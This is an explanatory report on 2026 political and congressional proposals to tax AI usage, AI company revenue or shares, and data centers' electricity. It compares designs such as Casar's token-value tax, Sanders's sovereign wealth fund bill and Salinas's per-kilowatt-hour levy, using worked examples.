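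Steyer planned to spend money from the token tax on the electrical grid, clean energy, housing, wildfire prevention and parks. He also promised to invest in training, apprenticeships and jobs that he thought AI could not replace, such as those in health care and education. A new state agency, the AI Worker Protection Administration, would manage investments in jobs and bring together union and civil society leaders, academics and technologists to write rules that protect workers. He also proposed expanding unemployment insurance but did not name a separate source of money for it.

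The uses he listed in May did not include the dividends promised in the March plan, although he left room for other uses. He had been ambivalent about cash from the start, as the March plan also stated that "Californians want jobs, not universal basic income".

Steyer's campaign did not estimate what the guarantee would cost or define who counts as "impacted by AI". It spoke of creating hundreds of thousands of jobs. As a rough estimate, if the state paid for 200,000 jobs at $60,000 each, the salary of the accounting firm's bookkeeper, wages alone would cost $12 billion a year. A 3% tax would need $400 billion in taxable AI sales to cover that. The state would pay less if private employers created some of the jobs.

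Paying for the guarantee from a wealth fund's returns would be even slower. At a 4% return, California would need a $300 billion fund to spend $12 billion a year. Steyer presumably meant to spend much of the tax as it came in, but that would leave less to invest for dividends. He would also have had to win a second statewide vote before collecting anything.

Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general and US health secretary, took a more cautious position. In a May press release, Steyer charged that Becerra had "no plan to tax AI companies or broadly share AI-generated wealth" and saw job losses from AI as inevitable. Becerra's own plan, *Artificial Intelligence*, does not propose an AI tax, but it does not rule one out. He wrote that if AI transforms the economy as fast as many people predict, the government must be ready to act by "adjusting tax, spending, and regulatory priorities".

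Under Becerra's plan, the state would continuously track AI's effects on wages and employment and use the findings to decide what training to fund. If the data showed a need, the state would follow with "broader policy intervention." This resembles the advice of economists who would wait for evidence of displacement before creating a special tax. It also commits him to very little, since he did not say what evidence would be enough or what the intervention would be. He promised support for workers changing jobs but did not say how he would fund it.

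Steyer's charge that Becerra considered job losses inevitable was unfair, at least to the plan Becerra published. He wrote there that automation was already eliminating jobs and that AI was speeding this up, but he also called for "doing whatever it takes to keep people employed". The plan is undated, however, and he may have published it after Steyer's attack.

The two Democrats were closer on data centers and computing. Both wanted data centers to cover their own energy costs, which is a charge for a service rather than an AI tax. Steyer also wanted them to help lower other customers' bills. Becerra promised to fund CalCompute, a public program intended to give startups, researchers and public institutions access to AI computing, and Steyer promised to give innovators the computing power they needed. A startup that received this help under Steyer could still have paid token tax on its AI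 use, unless the final law exempted small companies.

California puts all candidates for governor on one primary ballot, and the top two advance regardless of party. Becerra won 28.1% of the vote on June 2, the Republican Steve Hilton won 24.7%, and Steyer came third with 22.9%, according to the certified results in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results* (2026). The California Secretary of State (2026) reported that about 9.4 million people voted. Steyer missed second place by 166,287 votes. Becerra beat Hilton in November with about 66% of the vote.

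If Steyer had taken those votes from Hilton, a supporter of a token tax would have been on the November ballot in the most populous state. But the result is weak evidence about the tax because Steyer spent so heavily. He put $215 million of his own money into the race, according to WRTV's *Becerra wins spot in California governor's runoff, aims to succeed Newsom*. That is about $102 for each vote he received. Fortune (2026) reported that by late April, his Democratic rivals were accusing him of trying to buy the election, and he was spending nearly 30 times as much on advertising as the closest of them.

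Voters also had reasons unrelated to AI to reject him. Critics brought up his hedge fund's investments throughout the campaign. At the San Diego town hall, three protesters interrupted him over the fund's former stake in a private prison company that runs an immigration detention center nearby. Becerra ran on his more than 35 years in public office. A WRTV headline from the primary listed gas prices and housing costs as the dominant issues.

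The tax evidently did not make Steyer unacceptable to the left of the party, since 2.1 million people voted for him. But he finished third after promoting it for three months with far more money than his rivals, so it is hard to argue that it was a powerful vote-winner. Voters could have chosen Becerra for his experience or Steyer for his climate policies, whatever they thought of the tax.

### Bores in New York

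Alex Bores, a state Assembly member and former data scientist, proposed a token tax. He was already well known in AI politics for co-writing the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. His proposed "AI Dividend" was a federal program that "kicks in if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to his campaign memo, quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. He compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

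Bores gave a fuller account in an op-ed, *AI Is Moving Fast*. The program would start if labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) fell for a sustained period, if wages were squeezed in the sectors AI affects, or if AI raised productivity rapidly without matching job growth. The government would then pay Americans directly and fund retraining, education and AI oversight. Bores wanted the program to start automatically, based on economic conditions rather than politicians' discretion.

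An automatic trigger needs a numerical threshold, and the op-ed does not give one. It also needs a way to separate AI's effects from other causes. For example, labor force participation falls as the population ages, and competition from imports can reduce wages. Whether the productivity condition was met in November 2026 would have depended on the threshold Congress chose and how it measured AI's contribution.

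Bores also did not make clear whether the government would start collecting the token tax before the trigger was met. He described it as "a modest tax on commercial AI consumption", whose revenue would grow with the use of AI. If the government collected the tax from the beginning, it could build a reserve, but AI users would be paying for a program that might never start. If it waited for the trigger, the first unemployed workers would depend on what the tax raised in its first months.

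The token tax was one of three sources of money. The second was government stakes in leading AI companies, in the form of "out-of-the-money warrants". A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and it is out of the money when that price is above the current share price. For example, if a company's shares trade at $100, the government might receive warrants to buy 10 million shares at $500 each. If the share price then rose to $900, the government could buy $9 billion worth of shares for $5 billion, gaining $4 billion at the expense of the other shareholders.

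Warrants give the government a share of the wealth held in company stock, which a token tax mostly misses. They also cost an AI company's owners very little unless the company becomes enormously valuable. Bores wanted the government to obtain them early because he expected that demanding a stake would be much harder once companies had captured the gains.

However, a high share price is an imperfect sign that workers need help. Bores wrote that the warrants would pay off if the companies became "wildly successful at replacing human labor", but they would also pay off if the companies succeeded by making workers more productive. If competition kept the price of AI low, many people could lose their jobs while AI companies earned modest profits and the warrants stayed worthless. The token tax would still raise money in that case if Congress set it per token and not as a percentage of the price.

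The third source was a change to the tax code. Bores proposed smaller depreciation deductions for AI investments that lead to less work for people, and lower costs for hiring. This responds to the complaint that the code favors machines over workers, but the company that deducts the cost of the chips is often not the one that lays people off. Larkspur deducts the cost of its equipment, while an accounting firm that uses its AI lays off a bookkeeper. To decide how much Larkspur may deduct, the government would have to know what each of its customers did with the AI.

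In a statement to Semafor, Bores again described the payments as only part of the solution and combined the token tax with equity stakes. So even a clear victory would not have shown that voters supported the token tax by itself.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, who won the seat in November. AI companies' political groups spent heavily both for and against Bores, but the opposition was not a response to his tax. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded partly by AI investors and executives, announced in November 2025 that it would target him, five months before he released the AI Dividend. The dispute then was over the RAISE Act, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*.

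A Democrat who wanted stricter rules for AI companies could reasonably have voted for either Bores or Lasher, so the primary was not clearly a choice between regulating AI and leaving it alone. Shortly before the vote, a spokesperson for a group supporting Bores described the contest as a two-way race between the RAISE Act's author and a cosponsor, presumably Lasher. Lasher's victory shows that Bores's prominence on AI was not enough to win.

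### McMorrow and El-Sayed in Michigan

McMorrow, a state senator, released her jobs plan in late May. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* reports that she proposed a federal apprenticeship program to train people early in their careers for work that AI is unlikely to automate, along with larger unemployment benefits for workers whom AI displaces. She cited Acrisure, a Grand Rapids insurance company that had just announced more than 2,000 layoffs as it used more AI. She also drew on Michigan's experience with automation and globalization in the car industry.

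Reports conflict on how she would pay for this. According to NOTUS, her campaign said a new tax on large corporations' AI use would finance the apprenticeships through an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund. The New Republic similarly describes an apprenticeship program funded by a token tax. But Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes two separate charges. Companies that "automate away jobs" would pay into the apprenticeship fund, while a token tax on all companies using AI would support SNAP food assistance and Medicaid health coverage.

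An accounting firm that replaced its bookkeeper with an AI service would owe both the token tax and the automation levy. A competitor that bought the same service but kept its bookkeeper would owe only the token tax. The levy would raise the most money when layoffs were highest, which suits retraining, while the token tax would bring in steadier revenue for programs that people need every year.

Transformer's version therefore makes sense as policy and is the most detailed of the three. The New Republic gave the plan only a sentence and may have merged the two charges. But NOTUS had seen the plan before its release and attributed its description to the campaign, so it is unclear which charge was meant to fund the apprenticeships. The reports also differ on whether the tax on AI use would cover all companies or only large ones, and none gives a rate.

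The tax was one part of McMorrow's program on AI. In a separate essay on safety, *The Senate Is Sleepwalking into AI Disaster*, she did not mention a tax but called for independent testing of the most powerful models, tighter export controls on chips and a right to appeal AI decisions to a human. MIRS's *McMorrow Wants Law That AI System Can't Kill Someone* (2026) reports that she released the safety plan alongside the jobs plan, and quotes two AI safety researchers who praised it.

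McMorrow told Transformer that people had been asking her about AI throughout the campaign. At a brewery in Elk Rapids, in a county that Donald Trump won by more than 24 points in 2024, a Presbyterian minister described AI to her as the "greatest replacement". Such encounters show that people raised the subject without prompting, even in conservative areas. They are weak evidence of how many people cared, since those who attend a candidate's events are unusually interested in politics. The minister was also worried about AI in general and had not asked for a tax on it.

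Her two rivals did not propose a token tax. Representative Haley Stevens had sponsored legislation to help small businesses adopt AI and supported funding for the federal center that develops AI standards, but by late June she had not released an AI plan. Abdul El-Sayed had focused on data centers. NOTUS reports that he wanted requirements for the centers' energy use and job guarantees for communities that accepted them.

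El-Sayed went further in late June, when he released a plan for public ownership and control of AI companies. It included a public wealth fund inspired by Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. That bill would finance such a fund with a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies. El-Sayed proposed spending the money on education, job training, unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses. The New Republic's account does not establish that he adopted the 50% tax himself. He supported giving the public a share of AI wealth, which is the purpose of Sanders's tax, but this differs from supporting a charge on tokens or computing.

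He also wanted the public to have power over the companies, "because we also need some control". Leading AI developers would have to become public benefit corporations, which must weigh the public interest as well as profit. Voters or public officials would choose a majority of their board members. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would have to sell their stakes in AI developers. McMorrow's plan was much milder, because a token tax would not change who owns or manages these companies.

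El-Sayed won the nomination in the August 4 primary. McMorrow's defeat is hard to read as a rejection of taxing AI, since El-Sayed had proposed a more radical way of sharing the industry's wealth. His victory is also weak evidence of support for his own AI plan, which he released about five weeks before the primary, when polls already suggested that the race was mainly between him and Stevens. The candidates also disagreed about Israel and outside spending, including more than $2 million that a pro-Israel group had spent to support Stevens.

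### Other Democrats who ran on AI

Luke Bronin, who challenged Representative John Larson in Connecticut, told Axios that he supported tax policies to spread the wealth AI creates, together with retraining and investment in education and infrastructure (*Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns*). Those policies could include a token tax, but he could equally have meant higher taxes on capital gains or corporate profits.

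Axios named Bronin among four Democrats who had made AI central to their campaigns. It also named McMorrow and Bores, and the article concentrates on their plans for children's safety, data privacy and advanced models. The fourth, Evan Turnage, was running against Representative Bennie Thompson in Mississippi and focused on how the government should regulate AI. These candidates mostly promised rules for AI companies, and a tax was at most one item in a longer program.

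## Which bills in Congress would tax AI companies' usage, revenue or shares?

Four members of Congress proposed taxes on AI companies between March and September 2026. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a tax on revenue, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted half of each large company's shares. Representative Greg Casar wrote a tax on tokens and sales, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona put three taxes into one bill. None of the four proposals would tax compute in the strict sense, meaning chips or the calculations they perform. Kelly's bill would tax "computational processing" but measures it in data, and Casar dropped computing power from his plan between May and August.

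| | Schatz | Sanders | Casar | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March (plan) | June | August 6 | September 24 |
| Base | AI companies' revenue | Company shares | Token value or AI sales | Digital ads, AI usage, excess profits |
| Rate | Progressive, no figures | Half of the company | 2% of token value or 3% of sales, whichever is more | None reported |
| Who owes it | AI companies | Companies with over $200 million a year from AI | Large AI companies | Largest technology companies |
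| Use of the money | Retraining, income support, public jobs | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing | Public-interest jobs | Service jobs, small businesses, unemployment benefits |
| Cosponsors | Not introduced by May 18 | None by September 25 | Three | None by September 25 |

Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats, and the other three are Democrats. None of the three senators among them was up for election in 2026. Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner focused on data centers instead.

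### Schatz's plan for AI revenue

*AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that Schatz's office described its draft as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on revenue generated by AI companies. "Progressive" means that the rate rises with revenue. If the tax were 1% on the first $500 million and 4% on everything above that, a company with $1 billion in revenue would owe $25 million, while one with $10 billion would owe $385 million, about 15 times as much.

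Because the tax would be non-deductible, it would cost profitable companies more. A business can normally subtract an excise tax from its profit before calculating its income tax, so deducting a $25 million charge would save Larkspur $5.25 million at the 21% corporate rate if it were profitable. Schatz's bill would remove that saving. A company losing money would be affected only later, once it had profits.

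The description leaves open whether the tax would apply to everything an AI company earns or only to what it earns from AI. The difference hardly matters for a company like Anthropic, which sells little besides AI, but it determines whether Google would pay the tax on its search advertising.

Schatz wanted to spend the money on a national retraining program that would give displaced workers an income and health coverage while they trained. The federal government would also help states and cities hire people whose jobs had disappeared. A separate bill would set off "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. This trigger is more definite than the one Bores proposed a month later, but the response is vague.

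Schatz's tax was still only a plan on May 18, when Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had introduced an AI tax bill. It was probably still a plan on September 1, when Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) covered the AI tax proposals in Congress without mentioning it.

### Sanders's bill for half the shares

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, would collect its tax in shares rather than money. A company would issue new shares until the government held half of all its shares. If Larkspur had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Someone who owned 10% of the company before would then own 5%.

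Larkspur would pay no cash and its cost per token would stay the same, so it would have little reason to raise its prices. Shareholders would bear the loss, so this tax would reduce concentrated wealth much better than a usage tax would. But it would not directly slow automation, because an accounting firm could replace its bookkeeper as cheaply as before.

Whenever a company issued more shares, including to employees, it would have to give the government an equal number, so the tax is not quite the one-time levy that press reports describe. Say Larkspur is worth $10 billion, half of it the government's, and sells $1 billion of new shares to investors to pay for chips. The company is then worth $11 billion. The government owns half, or $5.5 billion, and the new investors own $1 billion, which leaves the original owners with $4.5 billion, down from $5 billion. AI developers that rely on new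 investment would presumably borrow more and sell fewer shares.

The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, chips and other AI hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust this compute threshold each year as training methods improved. Compute therefore helps determine which companies owe the tax, but any developer that owes it would give up half its shares, however much compute it used.

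Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets, but the clauses on hardware and data centers apply well beyond those three companies. A large company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business, and the tax would apply only to that part.

This is the only one of the four proposals with a published estimate of how much it would raise. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts the fund at $7 trillion at current valuations. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to be worth about $14 trillion together. The estimate therefore presumably includes chipmakers and cloud businesses as well as AI developers. The bill would let the government spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, or about $350 billion. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) puts that at around $1,000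 per American in the first year.

People would get the $1,000 only if Congress spent the whole amount on direct payments. The bill also lists health care, education, housing and the environment as uses, and leaves how to divide the money to later legislation.

Finding the cash for the yearly payout is a bigger problem. A fund can get cash from its shares through dividends or by selling them, and under the bill the payout must not require a sale. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because other shareholders own the other half. The leading AI developers are not profitable. The government could still choose to sell shares, which would shrink the public's stake, or borrow against the fund, which would add to the federal debt.

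A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would place representatives on company boards and instruct them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests.

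This gives the public a say over AI companies, which a tax on sales cannot do. It also creates a conflict, because the public's yearly payment depends on the value of the shares. A director who voted to delay a dangerous model or to keep staff might reduce everyone's check.

### Casar's change of mind about computing power

Of the four bills, Casar's has the most detailed tax on AI usage, but it differs considerably from his first proposal. In his May 28 op-ed, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he proposed measuring computing power as well as tokens so that companies could not manipulate the count. He also wanted AI providers to owe the tax, with a higher rate for AI that big corporations use.

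The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, which he introduced on August 6, would charge a company 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of its AI sales, whichever is larger. The tax would not be based on the number of tokens or on computing power. Dario Amodei suggested the same 3% rate in 2025.

Taxing the value of tokens instead of their number solves most of the problem that a tax on computing power was supposed to solve. Wamhoff and colleagues warn that a token tax would rest on a measurement that private companies control. Suppose Larkspur redesigns its tokens so that each one covers twice as much text. It would then sell 50 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion, and a tax on the number of tokens would fall by half. But Larkspur would have to charge $20 per million tokens instead of $10 to earn the same $1 billion, so a tax on their value would not change.

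Casar did not explain the change in the bill's announcement, but this is probably part of the reason. A tax on value is also easier to collect, because nobody routinely reports computing operations to the government. However, the tax no longer depends on the amount of computing, so revenue could stay flat if prices fall while usage grows.

The higher rate for corporate users also seems to have been dropped. Neither Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), nor the summary by the legislative tracking service PRIA, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, mentions it. Providers would still owe the tax, except on models that anyone can download.

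### The larger of two amounts

A company might have tokens worth $10 billion a year and AI sales of $12 billion. Sales can exceed token value because many customers pay a flat subscription and use less than they pay for. At the starting rates, 2% of token value is $200 million and 3% of sales is $360 million, so the company would owe the larger amount, $360 million.

The starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less. If unemployment is higher, a formula in the bill raises both rates. The last column of the table illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which high unemployment has doubled the rates to 4% and 6%.

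| Company | Token value | AI sales | 2% of token value | 3% of AI sales | Tax owed | Tax if rates doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells nearly all its AI | $10 billion | $12 billion | $200 million | $360 million | $360 million | $720 million |
| Gives half of it away | $10 billion | $5 billion | $200 million | $150 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Uses all of it in-house | $10 billion | $0 | $200 million | $0 | $200 million | $400 million |

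At the starting rates, the token calculation matters only when a company's AI sales are less than two thirds of what its tokens are worth. That would be rare for a company that bills by the token, but it could be common in two cases that a plain revenue tax would miss: a company that offers a free chatbot funded by advertising, and one that uses its own model to write its software.

The two summaries of the bill differ on which tokens count towards the token calculation. Casar's press release refers to the tokens that companies sell, while PRIA's summary refers to the tokens they process. PRIA's version makes more sense, because if only sold tokens counted, 2% of their value would almost always be less than 3% of the sales, and the calculation would be pointless. The bill's official title, as given in the congressional record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), also refers to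 "token usage".

Someone still has to decide what an unsold token is worth. If the company sells the same model to other customers, the price they pay is an obvious guide. A model used only by the company's own engineers has no price, and the company would have every reason to argue that the tokens are worth little.

According to PRIA, the sales calculation also includes certain dealings between related companies. Without that rule, Larkspur could set up a sister company, let it use the AI for free and report no sale. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, according to PRIA.

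Neither summary mentions an exemption for sales to businesses, which Korinek and Lockwood consider essential. In the earlier example of the software company that builds a tax-preparation tool on Larkspur's AI, a 3% tax on both Larkspur's sale and the software company's would total about 4.5% of the untaxed price. This assumes the software company is large enough to owe the tax and its product counts as AI. A 3% tax would still cause waste, but far less than a 10% tax.

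### Models that anyone can download

An ordinary token tax would not apply to a company that runs an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. Casar's proposal would tax that company, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs.

A large accounting firm that downloaded a model and used it to replace bookkeepers would owe the tax, but a rival that used the same model to help its bookkeepers work faster, and kept them all, would owe nothing. This provision is the closest the bill comes to taxing the displacement of workers, and it spares at least some of the useful applications that Pascual Restrepo worried about.

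Like a tax on layoffs, it also depends on proving replacement, which can be hard. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer associates. The government would have to judge the purpose of each deployment, and a firm can describe its purpose however it likes.

The rule treats purchased AI differently. If the rival bought its AI from Larkspur, Larkspur would owe 3% on the sale and would probably pass the tax on to the rival, even though the rival had kept its whole staff. Employers who want to use AI to help their workers would therefore pay less tax if they ran a downloaded model instead of buying AI.

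Even a firm that admitted to replacing bookkeepers might owe less tax by running an open-weight model itself. If it needed 4 billion tokens a year, they would cost $40,000 at Larkspur's price, and the 3% tax would be $1,200. With the open-weight model, there would be no sale to tax, so the firm would presumably owe 2% of the tokens' market value. If other companies sold access to the same model for $1 per million tokens, that value would be $4,000 and the tax would be $80.

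### Rates that rise with unemployment

In May, Casar cited the Universal Service Fund as a model for an adjustable rate. That federal program charges telephone companies a fee to subsidize service for low-income households, and the government resets the fee every quarter to raise the amount the program needs. The rates in Casar's bill instead follow the unemployment rate, whether or not they raise enough money.

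The bill measures unemployment with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' U-4 rate, which counts people who are out of work and looking for a job, plus "discouraged" workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a percentage point above the official rate. Official unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the bill's starting tax rates would almost certainly have applied.

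U-4 counts some people the official rate misses, but not a lawyer who loses her job to AI and takes a worse-paid one. The bill would give the Bureau $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study such effects, including lower pay and shorter hours, but the findings would not change the tax rate.

U-4 also doesn't measure why people are out of work. An oil shock or a banking crisis could push it past 5% and raise the tax on AI companies that hadn't displaced any workers. Casar could reasonably answer that unemployed people need jobs whatever the cause. That would justify the spending, but it is a weaker reason to make AI companies pay for it.

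Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports the bill, argues in the press release that the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. This is only partly true. The rates would stay low, but a company with $12 billion in AI sales would still owe $360 million in a year of full employment. Casar's tax would start a year after the bill became law, whereas Bores's insurance scheme was supposed to begin paying out only after a trigger.

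PRIA reports that the Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. A sudden collapse in employment might well count as one, and the AI companies would surely argue that it does. The program could then lose its funding just when the bill was supposed to increase it.

Casar promises that the tax would help cancel the tax break companies get for automating. For the accounting firm's bookkeeper, the tax would cancel about a quarter of that break. The firm saves $4,590 in payroll tax on her $60,000 salary, while a 3% tax on the $40,000 AI service that replaces her is $1,200. She costs $20,000 more than the AI before tax, so the firm would save money by replacing her with or without either tax. Casar wrote in May that slowing adoption would be "a feature as much as a bug", but at these rates the tax would not slow it much.

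### The Work Protection Administration

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new agency in the Department of Labor, the Work Protection Administration. It has the same initials as the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions during the Great Depression. Casar doesn't think a basic income could make mass unemployment tolerable, because he believes most Americans want useful work. He also thinks retraining alone is inadequate, and compares it to offering swimming lessons to the passengers of the Titanic.

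The original agency mostly put people on its own payroll. The new one would give competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits, which would do the hiring. PRIA lists 17 kinds of work that qualify, including child care, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. A person has to perform the main duties of each job, so a city could not use the money to buy an AI service.

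The jobs must be full-time, defined as at least 30 hours a week. Employers must provide health coverage comparable to what federal employees get, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to existing federal training programs each year. PRIA's summary does not mention any requirement that the people hired have lost a job to AI.

Casar's press release gives no estimate of revenue or of the number of jobs. Each $100 billion in taxable AI sales would bring in $3 billion at the starting rate. If a job with these benefits cost $80,000 a year, $3 billion would pay for 37,500 jobs for a year.

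His aim in May was to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, but the bill would raise far too little money to do that. The AI that replaced the bookkeeper would bring in $1,200 in tax, so it would take about 67 such replacements to pay for one new job. The bill would also tax AI that displaces nobody, but even $1 trillion in AI sales at a doubled rate of 6% would pay for only 750,000 jobs, less than half a percent of the labor force. Matching the job losses in a severe slump would require a tax many times higher, which would face the objections about driving AI companies abroad.

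The agency is supposed to favor permanent positions, but the tax rate that funds them falls back when unemployment falls. A school district that hired teaching aides during a slump could lose its grant in the recovery. If AI sales had grown enough by then, the lower rate might still raise enough to cover the grant.

Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California introduced the bill with Casar, and Ro Khanna of California joined on August 20. The House referred it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. The American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, a large union of public employees, support the bill. Their members do much of the work the grants would pay for. In Casar's press release, Ramzanali, whose paper on 34 ways to tax AI recommends none in particular, endorsed the jobs program.

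### Kelly's three taxes

Kelly first proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" in the fall of 2025. His announcement, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, referred to "contributions" from leading AI companies. The Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he introduced on September 24, 2026, called for taxes instead. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) lists taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms, but does not report the rates.

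The advertising tax would raise money at once, because Google and Meta already earn enormous sums from online ads. It would keep raising money if demand for AI collapsed, which makes the fund more secure but weakens its connection to the harm it is supposed to repair. An excess profits tax, by contrast, would collect nothing from a company that is losing money and might collect a great deal later. Roll Call writes that Kelly's fund depends on high profits, but that is strictly true only of the excess profits tax.

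Congress would advance the fund $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes would raise each year and got no immediate answer.

Kelly's most expensive promise may be to raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wages for 26 weeks. The $60,000 bookkeeper would receive $22,500 over that time. States already pay part of this benefit, but if the fund had to pay all of it, its first $30 billion would cover about 1.3 million people like her. The bill would also support entrepreneurs and small businesses, and pay for service jobs that lead to careers that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence.

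The bill from Kelly, whom Roll Call describes as a much-discussed presidential hopeful for 2028, had no cosponsors but many outside supporters. His office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, praised Kelly's "admirably detailed revenue proposals". Sperling and Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, had also helped Casar announce his bill in August, so they evidently did not see the two bills as competing.

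The usage tax is the part of the bill that sounds like a compute tax. Leahey (2026), who finds some of the bill's choices odd, quotes a Bloomberg Tax commentary saying that the bill taxes "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. That is about 1,700 words of English. This measure has a clear advantage over tokens because a kilobyte is the same size at every company, so a company could not lower its tax by splitting text into tokens differently.

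But the size of a file is a poor measure of the computing that produced it. Larkspur's model might work for an hour on a mathematical proof and return two pages of text, about half a unit. It might then make a one-megabyte picture, or 100 units, in a few seconds. If the tax counts only what the customer receives, the tax on the picture would be 200 times the tax on the proof. Larkspur could also halve the tax on the picture by compressing the file, without doing any less computing.

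## Which proposals would tax data centers instead?

Between May and October 2026, four Democrats in Congress proposed taxing data centers or ending their tax breaks: Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Mark Warner of Virginia and Ron Wyden of Oregon, and Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon. Their plans would tax compute indirectly, by making data centers more expensive to equip or run. Electricity use tracks computing better than file size does. Larkspur's chips draw power for the whole hour they spend on the mathematical proof but for only a few seconds on the picture, so a tax on electricity would fall mostly on the proof.

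Data center taxes are only loosely tied to AI computing. Newer chips do more calculations per kilowatt-hour, so a site that has them would owe less electricity tax for the same work. Data centers also do work that has little to do with AI, such as storing bank records and streaming films. And a tax on American sites misses computing done elsewhere. If Larkspur answered a Texan's question from a site in Canada, it would owe a token tax on American sales but not a data center tax. The reverse would be true if it answered a German's question from Virginia.

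People who live near data centers and worry about electricity bills, water and noise may also want the centers taxed, even if they don't expect AI to take anyone's job.

| | Warren | Warner | Wyden | Salinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 27 (op-ed) | July 21 | August 6 (white paper), October 23 (draft bill) | August 13 |
| Method | Tax on electricity | End of bonus depreciation | End of several tax breaks, plus a tax on receipts | Tax on electricity |
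| Rate | None given | No new tax | "Low single-digit" | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Sites covered | Bigger sites pay more | At least 20% AI use, no green building certificate | Most sites, with exemptions for small operators | Over 1 megawatt |
| Use of the money | Health care, education, jobs, unemployment benefits | Retraining and other help for workers | Mainly displaced workers | Housing, conservation, waste cleanup, roads, energy |

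### A cent per kilowatt-hour

Warren called for "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" in a TIME op-ed, reproduced in full in her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026). She did not give a rate, but she presented the tax as the first step in taxing AI companies directly, alongside a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains.

Salinas's bill, H.R. 10102, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours (100,000 kilowatts for 8,760 hours), so it would owe $8.76 million. If it pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for power, the tax would raise its electricity bill by an eighth.

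The bill applies only to sites with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt, but those sites would owe tax on all their electricity, including the first megawatt. A site that draws a constant 1.1 megawatts would owe about $96,000 a year, while one that draws 0.9 megawatts would owe nothing. An operator near the threshold would have a reason to build two small sites instead of a larger one, although that would be pointless for a company planning hundreds of megawatts.

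Rep. Andrea Salinas's office projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year (*Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers*, 2026), equal to the tax on about 200 of these 100-megawatt sites. The tax would also cover power that data centers generate for themselves. Five federal programs would get about $352 million each. That would increase funding for the Land and Water Conservation Fund by nearly 40% and more than double it for the Housing Trust Fund. The other three clean up hazardous waste, build roads and guarantee loans for energy projects.

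None of this money is set aside for displaced workers, and none would go directly to electricity customers. Salinas wants to make sure communities "aren't left footing the bill", but a family whose power bill rises would still have to pay it. The energy loans might eventually lower prices by adding supply. Warren's list of uses does not include help with electricity bills either, although she blames data centers for raising them. A more direct remedy is to charge data centers for the power plants and lines that utilities build to serve them. In March, seven technology companies agreed to pay these costs under President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers*.

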